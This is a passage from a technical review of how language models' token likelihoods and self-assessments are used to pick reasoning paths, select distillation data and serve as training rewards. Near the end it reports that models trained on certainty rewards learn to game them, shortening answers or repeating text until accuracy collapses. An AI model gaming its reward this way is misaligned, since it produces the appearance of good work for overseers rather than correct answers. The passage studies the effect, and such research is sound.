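- They replaced the scorer with a model of only 0.5 billion parameters.

In the first version of the results, Qwen's average accuracy was 48.66% with normal scoring, 49.41% with earlier steps hidden and 47.99% with the small scorer. Both changes should have made selection much worse if the scores measured whether each step follows from the ones before. The researchers concluded that the scores mainly measure local fluency and familiar answer formats.

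Some of those numbers are wrong. Four of the five baseline figures for Phi in one table repeat Qwen's, so the large drop reported for Phi probably comes from a copying error. Another table gives Phi's baseline as 31.88%. Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K also appears as about 36%, although the same model solved about 96% of the much harder MATH-500. More detailed tables in a later version put its GSM8K accuracy at 96.5%. The averages below, in percent, come from those later tables and weight the five benchmarks equally.

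| Model | Score | Normal | Sentences shuffled | Small scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Self-certainty | 83.4 | 83.1 | 79.4 |
| Qwen | Mean log-probability | 81.1 | 82.5 | 79.2 |
| Qwen | Entropy | 80.9 | 78.9 | 79.6 |
| Llama | Self-certainty | 47.1 | 44.8 | 44.7 |
| Llama | Mean log-probability | 45.2 | 43.4 | 44.9 |
| Llama | Entropy | 45.8 | 43.5 | 43.8 |
| Phi | Self-certainty | 45.2 | 43.9 | 44.6 |
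| Phi | Mean log-probability | 45.6 | 43.4 | 43.6 |
| Phi | Entropy | 44.3 | 44.0 | 44.2 |

The drops are small but fairly consistent. Shuffling lowered accuracy in eight of the nine rows, with an average drop of 1.2 points across all nine. Using the small scorer lowered it in every row, by 1.6 points on average.

### How much selection had to lose

A small drop matters only in relation to what the score had gained. If a random path is right with probability $R$, and selection is right with probability $S$ normally and $S'$ after a disruption, the share of the benefit that survives is

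$$\frac{S' - R}{S - R}$$

Suppose $R$ is 44%, $S$ is 47% and $S'$ is 45%. Accuracy falls by only two points, but the gain from selection falls by two thirds, from three points to one. The published tables do not include the accuracy of a random path, so the share of the gain lost in the published results is unknown.

In Kang and colleagues' test with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, choosing the best of eight paths by self-certainty raised accuracy by 5.5 points on MATH and 5.2 points on GSM8K. In the disruption experiments, shuffling the sentences lowered the Llama model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 52.2% to 46.2%, a larger change than the gain on MATH, and lowered its accuracy on GSM8K by 3.9 points. The comparison is rough because the prompts and sampling settings differ, but these figures suggest that sentence order matters a good deal for this model on mathematics.

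Accuracy had little room to drop in other parts of the experiment. On GPQA, the Llama model scored 24.8% before any disruption, the same as guessing. Qwen was close to the ceiling on MATH-500, at 97.6% with self-certainty. Two further tests, one that paraphrased the sentences and one that cut off the later part of each path, used only Qwen on MATH-500. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, or one question in 500.

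The scorer compares the ten shuffled paths with one another, so if shuffling lowered every path's score by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same. The ranking could therefore miss an effect of shuffling on the scores. Comparing each path's score with that of its own shuffled copy would test more directly whether the score changes when the reasoning is broken.

The experiments show that much of the ranking is preserved when the steps are out of order or the scorer is weak. A model with 0.5 billion parameters can hardly follow a GPQA argument, so it probably uses shallow cues. Whether the scores also contain deeper information seems to depend on the model and the benchmark.

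### Subtracting the fluent part

The same researchers proposed a score meant to isolate the links between steps. If $R(z)$ is the ordinary score of path $z$ and $\hat{R}(z)$ is its score with the earlier steps hidden, the contrastive score is

$$R_{\text{causal}}(z) = R(z) - \alpha\,\hat{R}(z)$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.5. The idea is easiest to see with log-probabilities and $\alpha = 1$. For a step $s_t$ after question $x$, the difference is

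$$\log p(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}) - \log p(s_t \mid x)$$

This score measures how much more likely the earlier steps make the new one. A stock phrase that is equally likely with or without them adds nothing to the score.

The paper's text reports a small improvement, from 38.72% with self-certainty to 39.11% with the contrastive version. In the later tables, however, the contrastive version does worse on all five benchmarks, averaging 57.9% against 58.6% for self-certainty. It is also less sensitive to disruption, contrary to its purpose. Shuffling lowers the contrastive result by 1.0 point and the self-certainty result by 1.3, and using the small scorer lowers them by 1.8 and 2.3 points.

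One weakness of the formula is that it favors repetition. A sentence that repeats an earlier one is far more likely when the scorer can see the original, so it gets a large contrast without advancing the argument.

### Reading the most confident paths

Reading the paths is another way to find out what a score picks. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked people to look for signs of poor reasoning in sampled paths, and the readers flagged paths with low model confidence significantly more often. This agrees with the selection results for P(True) on short solutions.

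The evidence on likelihood-based confidence is more mixed. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 paths per question from nine models on six benchmarks. Their confidence score is the average probability of the least likely tenth of a path's tokens. GPT-4o-mini then rated paths from 1 to 5 on whether they were logically consistent, flowed from step to step, contained only useful steps and kept to the facts of the problem.

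To check these ratings, ten people rated 500 paths without seeing the model's ratings. The human and model ratings differed by at most one point for 78% of the paths and had a rank correlation of 0.73. Only one person rated each path, so the study could not measure how closely people agree with one another. The rating model was also given the correct answer, which may have raised its ratings for paths that reached that answer.

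For 50 questions per model and benchmark, Pathak and colleagues compared the most confident path with a random one from the remaining 15. The table gives the average ratings, rescaled to 0–100.

| Model | Random path | Most confident path | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 62.3 | 69.9 | +7.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 79.2 | 84.2 | +5.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.0 | 73.5 | +3.5 |
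| Phi-4 | 76.5 | 78.7 | +2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.6 | 58.3 | −3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 74.4 | 70.9 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.2 | 64.0 | −9.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 41.8 | 29.4 | −12.3 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 74.0 | 60.6 | −13.4 |

Choosing paths by confidence led to worse reasoning for five of the nine models. The effect was largest for Phi-4-Reasoning, whose most confident paths often contained a short, correct solution followed by thousands of characters of repetition. One path calculated that reading a 249-page book in three days requires reading 83 pages a day, then repeated its final answer for about 8,600 characters.

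Repetition can raise a path's score without changing the solution, even if the score averages only the least likely tokens. Suppose a path has ten tokens with a probability of 0.3 each and ninety with a probability of 0.9 each. The least likely tenth averages 0.3. If the model adds 900 repeated tokens with a probability of 0.99 each, the least likely tenth is now all 100 original tokens, which average 0.84.

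A low rating therefore does not always mean a wrong answer. Across all questions, the most confident tenth of Phi-4-Reasoning's paths were right 79.3% of the time, the highest figure among the nine models, but their average rating was only 69.7. The most confident tenth of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's paths were right 77.1% of the time and had an average rating of 88.5. The repetition will bother people who want a readable solution, though it may not matter to those who need only the final answer.

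### Where stated confidence comes from

A model's rating of its own answer could simply reflect how probable the answer's tokens were, or it could be a separate assessment. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) investigated this mainly with Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. The prompt contained the question, the model's answer, a line break and a request for a confidence rating, with no written reasoning before the rating.

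A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break can depend on the question and the answer but not on the later request. If those activations already contain the confidence that the model goes on to state, the model must have assessed the answer before anyone asked it to.

Several interventions support this account:

- Adding a "high confidence" direction to the activations at the line break raised the stated confidence, and adding the opposite direction lowered it. The same edit one token later had no effect.
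- Copying the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, although the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence had no such directional effect.
- With a short prompt, preventing the model from looking back at the line break when it gave its rating changed about 21% of ratings. Preventing it from looking back at the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than blocking an irrelevant position.

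With a longer prompt, blocking the line break had no effect either, perhaps because the information also passed through the tokens in between. The researchers think the rating comes mainly, but not entirely, from this stored assessment. Most of the findings also held for Qwen 2.5 7B and for a reasoning model, Magistral Small. In Magistral, removing the information only at the line break had little effect, because the written reasoning also contained it.

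Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Stated confidence therefore reflects more than token probabilities, but it was slightly worse at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for the answer's mean log-probability. Some of the additional information could affect the rating without bearing on whether the answer is right.

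*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies a small group of components in the model's middle and late layers as one likely source of inflated ratings. These components raise the rating whether or not the answer is correct, and they overlap little with the longer pathway that retrieves facts. A model could therefore assess an answer reasonably well and still overstate its confidence when it writes the rating.

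*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) uses a simpler test, in which a short story makes clear what the model should know about which of three boxes holds a pencil. If the story rules out two boxes, the pencil must be in the third, but if it rules out only one, the pencil could be in either of the other two. Qwen3-4B was overconfident in its wording and its numerical ratings, and it declined to answer too seldom.

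The classifier that Cacioli trained on Gemma 3 4B's activations performed best, with an AUROC of 0.837, when it used a middle layer's activations at the last token of the answer. It was trained on answers labeled right or wrong, so its success shows that those activations contain information about correctness, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information.

### Does stated confidence add to token probabilities?

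Letting a model decline to answer can test whether it acts on its confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) first had models answer 1,000 four-choice factual questions. They recorded the probability of each chosen option and, in a separate pass, the model's stated confidence. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to decline.

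Token probabilities and stated confidence both helped predict which questions a model would decline. Stated confidence improved the prediction from token probabilities in all four models, even though it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. It therefore contains some information about what the model will do that token probabilities lack. This information would help choose among paths only if it concerned correctness, which this experiment does not show.

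The researchers also changed Gemma 3 27B's activations directly to push it towards low or high confidence. From the strongest push towards low confidence to the strongest push towards high confidence, the share of questions it declined fell from 66.5% to 7.0%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, as one would expect if it had begun to answer harder ones.

The size of that effect needs careful interpretation because of how the researchers chose the direction for the push. They compared questions where the best answer was much more probable than declining with questions where the margin was small, so pushing along that direction should make declining less likely almost by construction. The result shows that these activations control the decision, but it is weaker evidence that they represent a general sense of being right.

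### Self-evaluation without self-knowledge

Self-evaluation might have an advantage over an outside judge because the model has access to its own internal state. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested for this advantage in 21 open-weight models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters.

They used pairs of sentences that were nearly identical except that one was grammatical and the other was not. A model's direct preference between sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$ is the difference in their log-probabilities:

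$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log p(S_1) - \log p(S_2)$$

To measure the prompted preference, the researchers asked the model which sentence was better, or whether each was acceptable, and compared the log-probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". This method resembles P(True).

A model with privileged access to its own probabilities should predict them better than it predicts another model's. Two models may differ for many reasons, so the fairest comparison is with a near twin, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point. A model's prompted preferences matched its own direct preferences no better than they matched its twin's. The correlation between prompted and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even though both methods usually identified the grammatical sentence.

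The researchers repeated the test with word prediction, where models had to choose the more likely next word in news, encyclopaedia articles, nonsense sentences and random strings of words. They again found that models had no advantage in judging themselves. The nonsense sentences and random strings are especially useful because they have no correct answer that could make all the models agree.

This null result concerns language and does not rule out self-knowledge about mathematical reasoning. The models also had no training in reporting their own states. Song, Mahowald and Hu note that Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour and found that they predicted it better than other models did, though without the same control for similarity.

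The result is consistent with an assessment stored at the line break. In those experiments, the researchers supplied the answer in the prompt. A model's activations depend only on the text before them, so the model would process the same answer in the same way if another model had written it. P(True) may therefore work because the model reads solutions competently, without any special access to how it produced them. If so, a different model of similar ability might judge the paths just as well, and one that reads solutions better might judge them better.

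## Choosing a student's training examples by likelihood

The selection tests above are about finding the path with the right answer. In distillation, the candidates usually all have the right answer, because a program can check the teachers' final answers against the key and discard the wrong paths. The remaining task is to choose the paths that will teach a particular student best.

Several methods choose training examples using the probabilities the student assigns to them before training. A high likelihood indicates that the text is familiar to the student and so probably easy to learn, but it is not evidence that the text is correct. In the three-path egg example, the most likely path ended in the wrong answer. The student also most needs to learn from the problems it gets wrong, so these methods need a separate check on correctness.

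### The response the student finds most likely

The simplest method is GRAPE, which Zhang, Dai and Peng proposed in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025). It collects responses to each question from several models, computes each response's mean log-probability under the student, and keeps the one with the highest value.

The argument for GRAPE starts from the fact that fine-tuning uses much less data than pre-training. A pretrained model has learned from a vast range of text, and training it on a small set of examples in a very different style could distort what it knows. The model might forget earlier skills or pick up accidental features of the examples. Training on text to which the student already assigns high likelihood should reduce both risks.

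Zhang and colleagues tested this on responses from six models to about 80,800 coding, maths and logic problems, after filtering the responses by their answers. The table gives each student's average score on coding and maths tests after training.

| Student | GRAPE | Only the strongest model's responses | Three times as many random responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 36.3 | 32.7 | 32.7 |
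| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.5 | 38.8 | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.1 | 18.9 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 42.9 | 39.4 |

This experiment has no randomly chosen training set of the same size for comparison, but a second experiment, which used 350,400 general instructions, does. On MATH, GRAPE beat random choice by 4.0 to 4.6 points for all three students. Choosing the least likely response did worse than random choice on average.

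Likelier text is not always better training material. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on solutions from an already trained copy of itself, which should be likely under the model, its average score was 29.4, compared with 36.8 when it was trained on the original dataset. They attribute the lower score to the lack of variety in self-generated solutions.

### Why long paths break the whole-path average

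Just, Ko and Jia (2025), in *The Signal Is in the Steps*, tested GRAPE's score on reasoning paths of more than 12,000 tokens, all with correct answers. The score still worked when one teacher had written all the paths. They sorted paths from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, into thirds by mean log-probability and trained a student on each third. The student scored 35.3% before training. It scored 32.0% after training on the least likely third, 34.9% after the middle third and 38.2% after the likeliest, so only the likeliest third helped.

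The score failed when the paths came from three teachers: QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The students assigned the highest average likelihood to Qwen3-32B's paths but were least accurate after training on them. They were most accurate after training on QwQ-32B's paths.

The main problem is that long paths repeat themselves, which raises their mean log-probability. In one example, a path calculates the answer 177, checks it and then states it again. The student's probability for the final digit rises each time:

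| Occurrence of "177" | Log-probability of the last 7 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| First calculation | −1.83 | 16.0% |
| Check | −0.10 | 90.4% |
| Final answer | −0.00003 | 99.99% |

Only the first log-probability reflects how hard the calculation was for the student. By the end, the student can copy the digit from the earlier text. The average of all three is −0.64, much higher than the original −1.83.

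The student also assigns a higher probability to an error when the error is repeated. In "1+1 is 3, so the answer is 3", it gives the first 3 a probability of 4.9% and the second 97.7%.

Just and colleagues measured the effect by comparing each token's log-probability given all the preceding text with its log-probability given only a short stretch of it. For all three teachers, the full text raised the log-probability more towards the end of the path. The increase was largest for Qwen3-32B, which writes verbose and repetitive paths. This helps explain why the teacher with the highest likelihood was the worst one to learn from.

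### Scoring each step in its local context

Their alternative is a local score. A separate language model divides the path into steps $s_1, \dots, s_p$. The student then scores each step given only the question $x$ and the $k$ steps before it:

$$\text{local}(s_i) = \frac{1}{|s_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|s_i|} \log p(s_{i,t} \mid x, s_{i-k}, \dots, s_{i-1}, s_{i,<t})$$

Here $s_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of step $i$, $s_{i,<t}$ is the part of the step before it, and $|s_i|$ is the step's length in tokens. The score for the path is the plain average over steps:

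$$\text{score}(z) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \text{local}(s_i)$$

Unlike in GRAPE, the student cannot copy from text outside the window, and every step has the same weight, so a rambling 500-token step counts no more than a 10-token calculation.

For each of 817 maths problems, Just and colleagues used each rule to pick one path from the three teachers' pooled paths. The table gives average accuracy in percent on seven maths tests.

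| Student | Before training | Random | GRAPE | Lowest local score | Highest local score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.3 | 40.7 | 41.2 | 39.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 44.5 | 65.1 | 63.2 | 62.3 | 72.6 |

For the larger student, GRAPE did worse than random choice, and the local score beat GRAPE by 9.4 points. It also beat GRAPE by 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond and by 2.9 on hard coding problems, although all the training problems were mathematical. The gain for the smaller student is less certain, because about half of the local score's 2.8-point lead over GRAPE comes from one test of Chinese maths problems, on which accuracy rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

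When the window covered 5% to 25% of the preceding steps, the local score ranked the three teachers in order of the student accuracy they produced. At 50% to 75%, the order moved back toward GRAPE's ranking. This supports repetition as the cause, because a longer window gives the student more text to copy from.

Just and colleagues also offer a broader explanation, that students learn by recombining familiar steps. They compared solutions to test problems with the training data and found much closer matches for single steps (average similarity 0.935) than for whole solutions (0.760). This is weak support, since short pieces of text usually have closer matches than long ones in any large collection.

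The local score has weaknesses too. If a path contains an early mistake and the later steps follow consistently from it, those steps can all score well. The score also misses repetition inside the window. Both 3s in "1+1 is 3, so the answer is 3" would normally fall within one step, so the second would get as high a probability as it does under GRAPE.

### Improbable tokens that the student ranks highly

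Training on the data GRAPE selected also gave a lower training loss than training on the locally selected data, but it led to lower accuracy. A student can fit familiar text easily and learn little from it.

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, found the same trade-off across teachers. They used surprisal, the negative log-probability, which is higher for less likely text. The student Qwen2.5-7B reached 52.0% accuracy when trained on paths from Qwen3-8B, which had an average surprisal of 0.65. It reached 47.6% with Magistral-Small's more likely paths (0.55) and only 42.7% with GPT-OSS-20B's much less likely ones (1.36).

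Their score, the rank-surprisal ratio, tries to find this middle ground by looking at rank as well as probability. A token has rank 1 if the student considers it the most likely next token, rank 2 if it comes second, and so on. For a path $z$,

$$\text{RSR}(z) = \frac{\sum_i \min(\text{rank}(z_i),\, 100)}{\sum_i -\log p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i})}$$

Lower is better. Capping the rank at 100 stops a few bizarre tokens from dominating the sum. Three invented tokens show how the ratio behaves:

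| Token | Probability | Surprisal | Rank | Rank divided by surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 0.9 | 0.105 | 1 | 9.5 |
| Unexpected but plausible | 0.1 | 2.30 | 2 | 0.87 |
| Alien to the student | 0.001 | 6.91 | 50 | 7.2 |

The second token has a low absolute probability, so the student can learn from it, but the student still ranks it second. The ratio is lowest for tokens like this.

The formula divides one sum by another because averaging the tokens' separate ratios would be unstable. When the student is almost certain of a token, that token's surprisal is near zero, so its ratio can reach the millions.

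Unlike GRAPE, the ratio penalises repetition. A path of 100 tokens with an average rank of 3 and an average surprisal of 1 has a ratio of 3. If the path then repeats itself for another 100 tokens, each ranked first with a probability of 0.99, the ratio worsens to 3.96, but the mean log-probability improves from −1 to about −0.5.

Yang and colleagues trained five students on paths from each of 11 teachers and measured how well each score predicted a student's accuracy on maths tests. Ignoring sign, the average rank correlation was 0.86 for the rank-surprisal ratio, 0.49 for average surprisal, 0.51 for a version of the local score, 0.52 for a judge model's quality rating and 0.53 for path length. Each correlation is based on only 11 teachers. The ratio's correlation also depends on the cap, falling from 0.86 with a cap of 100 to 0.70 with a cap of 50 and 0.82 with a cap of 500. If the researchers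 chose 100 because it worked best on these students, 0.86 is somewhat too high an estimate for new students.

A more direct experiment used each rule to choose one of 33 paths, three from each teacher, for each of 5,000 problems. The next table gives average accuracy on four maths tests.

| Rule | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.2 | 22.1 | 45.7 | 53.9 | 27.9 |
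| Longest path | 71.4 | 27.3 | 45.4 | 51.3 | 27.1 |
| Lowest average surprisal (GRAPE) | 73.4 | 23.5 | 46.4 | 53.3 | 28.9 |
| Highest judge rating | 73.4 | 25.6 | 51.8 | 59.1 | 32.8 |
| Lowest rank-surprisal ratio | 78.6 | 28.5 | 53.2 | 61.4 | 34.8 |

GRAPE was only slightly better than random choice for most students, and the judge matched or beat it for all five. The ratio beat the judge by 1.4 to 5.2 points. Some of the candidates were incorrect, so the judge may have beaten GRAPE partly by avoiding wrong paths.

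### A less favourable comparison

In *LARK*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the same rules on a pool of the same design, with 33 paths from 11 teachers for each of 5,000 problems. Their own score, also called LARK, estimates how quickly the student's training loss would fall. It favours paths to which the student assigns low probability but where the student's wrong guesses are concentrated on a few alternatives. The table shows each rule's average over AIME, AMC (an easier American contest), MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond when it chose one path per problem.

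| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.4 | 21.0 | 32.8 |
| Longest path | 41.5 | 20.6 | 25.6 |
| Highest judge rating | 48.7 | 22.7 | 30.1 |
| GRAPE | 46.4 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Local score | 49.5 | 22.8 | 33.5 |
| Rank-surprisal ratio | 50.9 | 22.5 | 32.4 |
| LARK | 58.0 | 26.3 | 41.1 |

GRAPE did worse than random selection for all three students, and the local score and the ratio mostly did only slightly better than random. However, these averages count a problem as solved if any of five attempts is correct. Five blind guesses on a four-choice question include the right option 76% of the time, and no student reached that figure on GPQA, so the GPQA scores probably depend a good deal on how often a student gave a readable answer.

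On the three maths tests alone, without GPQA, GRAPE trails random choice by 1.7 points instead of 7.8 for Llama-3.2-3B, and beats it by 2.2 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The local score and the ratio beat random choice by 1.5 to 3.9 points for these two students. LARK still scores higher than both.

LARK's success is further evidence against choosing the likeliest path. For Qwen2.5-7B, the tokens in the paths LARK selected had an average probability of 0.28, compared with 0.45 in the whole pool.

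The two studies also disagree about which teachers are good. For Qwen2.5-7B, Yang and colleagues found that Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus and the two GPT-OSS models were the worst of the 11 teachers, but Yu and colleagues found that all three produced some of the best students on AMC. A stricter limit on output length in the second study could explain this, because students tend to copy the length of their teacher's outputs and might reach the limit before answering. Choosing the longest paths was also much more harmful in that study. The ranking of selection rules seems to depend on test conditions as well as on the student.

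### Scoring only the sentences after an error

A student that goes wrong at one point in a solution may need help mainly at that point. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and Shen, November 2026) builds a selection method on this idea. The student attempts each problem five times. If any attempt fails, the teacher receives one wrong path and writes five corrections, each keeping the part before the first error and continuing from there. The method discards corrections with wrong answers.

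It then scores the rest by the first eight sentences of the new text. If $h$ is the part of the student's path that the teacher kept, $c$ is the continuation, and $W$ is the number of tokens in those eight sentences, the branching-point score is

$$\frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=1}^{W} \log p(c_i \mid x, h, c_{<i})$$

The method selects the candidate with the highest score. The score leaves out later sentences because they follow from text that is already correct, so the student tends to assign them high likelihood in every candidate, which makes the candidates harder to tell apart.

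On five sets of maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 79.0% after training on the corrections with the highest branching-point scores. It averaged 76.6% when the corrections were chosen at random from the same correct candidates, and 77.3% when they were chosen by a score covering the whole correction. DeepSeek-Math-7B averaged 80.0% with the branching-point score and 79.0% with random choice.

The eight-sentence window was the best of six that Zhu and colleagues tried. Windows of two and four sentences gave 77.1% and 76.7%, no better than scoring everything, while windows of 16 and 32 gave 78.6% and 78.2%. They seem to have picked the window by accuracy on the same five test sets, which inflates the result a little.

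Much more of the method's success comes from how the teacher writes the corrections. The teacher gets a different prompt depending on whether the student keeps making the same mistake, makes a different one each time or fails only occasionally. Replacing these prompts with a single one lowered Llama's average to 72.9%. When choosing among corrections written with that single prompt, the branching-point score beat whole-correction scoring by only half a point.

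### Judging a path by the answer it makes likely

The scores so far measure how familiar the reasoning is. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient CoT Distillation*, measure instead how much the reasoning helps the student predict the correct answer $y^*$. Their score for reasoning $r$ is a ratio of two perplexities:

$$\frac{\text{perplexity}(y^* \mid x, r)}{\text{perplexity}(y^* \mid x)}$$

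Suppose a student gives the one-token answer 18 a probability of 0.05 after reading only the question, and 0.8 after reading the question and a path. The perplexities are 20 and 1.25, so the ratio is 1.25/20 = 0.0625, and a lower ratio is better.

The denominator is the same for every path to a question, so the ranking depends only on how likely the correct answer is after the reasoning. This is much like PiCSAR's answer term, but with the answer key in place of the path's own answer. A path that simply states the right answer at the end can score very well, whatever its reasoning. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio may not match logical soundness.

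They even keep some paths with wrong final answers, if the reasoning makes the correct answer more likely, and train the student on the correct answer. With a 250-million-parameter student, this scored 0.5 to 1.3 points higher on four benchmarks than using only correct paths. With an even smaller student, dropping the perplexity ratio from selection lowered accuracy on five of seven benchmarks, including SVAMP, where it fell from 11.3% to 7.3%. A judge model also judged the reasoning better in low-ratio paths than in high-ratio paths.

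These students were tiny, and their teacher was a GPT-3 model. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) tried the method on newer models in *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories*, and the advantage mostly disappeared. For each question, the method chose one of three paths from DeepSeek-R1. Compared with choosing at random, this lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average maths accuracy from 51.8% to 50.7% and raised that of two small Llama models by about one point. Repeating the random-choice training with different seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B, so differences of this size could easily be noise.

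One teacher's three paths may be too similar for the choice among them to matter much. Luo and colleagues did better by training a smaller model to rewrite paths that contained abandoned attempts, so that they were more predictable to the student. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's maths average to 54.2%. Replacing such paths with ones that had no abandoned attempts gave an average of only 52.7%.

### Choosing a teacher before generating the data

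Generating thousands of long paths with every available teacher takes a lot of compute, so it helps to identify a good teacher from a small sample. The strongest model is often not the best teacher. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.1% on the maths tests and Qwen3-8B scored 82.5%, but Qwen2.5-3B reached 34.2% after training on Qwen3-8B's paths and only 29.6% after training on DeepSeek-R1's.

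Just and colleagues found that they could rank their three teachers correctly with the local score using only 200 problems. Yang and colleagues tried a harder task, choosing among six teachers using 200 paths from each. For each rule, they averaged student accuracy over the two teachers it ranked highest, across five students.

| Rule for choosing teachers | Average student accuracy |
|---|---|
| Lowest average surprisal | 45.6 |
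| Most parameters | 45.7 |
| Longest paths | 45.7 |
| Highest judge rating | 46.3 |
| Lowest rank-surprisal ratio | 48.3 |
| Best two teachers in hindsight | 48.7 |

Picking teachers at random would average about 45.3, so choosing them by likelihood was almost useless here. The ratio came close to the best possible result, but it ranked Qwen3-30B-Thinking first for all five students, so this test gives little evidence that it can match different students with different teachers.

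In *From Weeks to Hours*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (November 2026) choose a teacher without generating any reasoning. They have each candidate rephrase a sample of questions, cut each rephrasing off at 100 tokens, and compute the student's average loss (its average surprisal) on this text. They select the teacher whose text gives the lowest loss. The rationale is that if the student already assigns high probability to the teacher's wording, training can focus on the mathematics.

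To test the rule, Jin and colleagues trained a student on different teachers' answers to the same 1,000 maths questions. Teachers with a higher rephrasing loss produced worse students. A passage of 100 tokens has little room for the repetition that makes long paths look familiar, which may explain why this measure worked when average surprisal failed among the six teachers. The rule applies only to choosing teachers. When choosing problems, the same researchers want difficult ones, so they look for a high loss on the first 100 tokens, measured after slightly altering the student's parameters.

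## Training a model on likelihoods or on its own grades

Using a score to select among sampled responses does not change the model, so the score only has to be reliable on text the model already writes. Training on the score changes what the model writes. If repetition or a bare guess earns a high score, the model learns to produce more of it, and a flaw in the score that affected only a few selections can end up affecting nearly every response.

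Most of the methods below use reinforcement learning. The model samples a group of responses to one question, and each response gets a number, the reward. Training then makes responses that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. In maths and code, the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, which requires an answer key or a set of tests. The alternatives have different requirements:

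| Reward for a sampled path | Needs reference answers | Needs another model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's certainty about its own tokens | No | No |
| Teacher's log-probability minus the student's | No | Yes |
| Likelihood of the known answer after the path | Yes | No |
| The model's own yes-or-no verdict | No | No |
| Marks on a rubric that the model wrote | In some versions | In some versions |
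| Agreement with the model's own majority vote | Only to set a threshold | No |

### Rewarding certainty

Intuitor, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2025, replaces the correctness reward with self-certainty. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, tested this reward on programming, along with negative entropy, mean log-probability and the average gap between the two most likely tokens:

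$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(p_i^{(1)} - p_i^{(2)}\big)$$

Here $p_i^{(1)}$ and $p_i^{(2)}$ are the highest and second-highest probabilities at position $i$. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems, with 16 samples per problem. The table shows the model's accuracy on LiveCodeBench in percent. Step numbers are approximate.

| Reward | Peak accuracy | Step of peak | Final accuracy | Final step |
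|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.2 | 50 | 9.3 | 200 |
| Negative entropy | 16.6 | 30 | 13.9 | 160 |
| Mean log-probability | 15.1 | 50 | 13.9 | 170 |
| Gap between top two tokens | 15.0 | 40 | 13.3 | 150 |

A copy of the model that trained on real test results reached 15.4% at step 100 and did not collapse. Certainty was about as good a reward as running the tests for the first 30 to 50 steps, but after that it made the model worse. The gap-trained model also got worse at mathematics, which was not in the training data. Between steps 80 and 105, the share of AIME 2024 problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 76.7% to 60.0%.

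In the paper's main account, the certainty rewards shortened the average response from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, while the test-trained model still wrote about 5,300. Words typical of reasoning became less than half as common, and repetition rose at least 17-fold. The paper's more detailed results, with 16 samples per problem, conflict with this account, because only self-certainty shortened the responses and the other three rewards lengthened them to the 8,192-token limit. Either change can raise certainty, because a short response skips the difficult steps and repeated text is easy to predict.

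By step 105, self-certainty training had also raised the scores of both correct and incorrect programs, and the scores separated the two less well than they did in the test-trained model. A reward that is weakly related to correctness at first can therefore lose that relation as the model learns to maximise it.

### What delays the collapse

The sharpening theory described earlier includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, which Jin and colleagues left out of their main runs. Adding a small penalty slowed the collapse under self-certainty. Accuracy was still 13.0% at step 80, although responses had already shrunk to about 1,460 tokens. With the penalty, mean log-probability and the top-two gap reached final accuracies of 14.2% and 14.1%, the best of any setting for a certainty reward trained that way. The penalty did not help with entropy.

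Sampling fewer responses per problem also seemed to help. With eight samples instead of 16, the self-certainty model scored 14.6% after 80 steps and still wrote about 3,000 tokens per response. That run stopped much earlier than the main one, so it might have collapsed later. Updating the model three times on each batch instead of once made results worse, and the model trained on the entropy reward ended at 8.3%.

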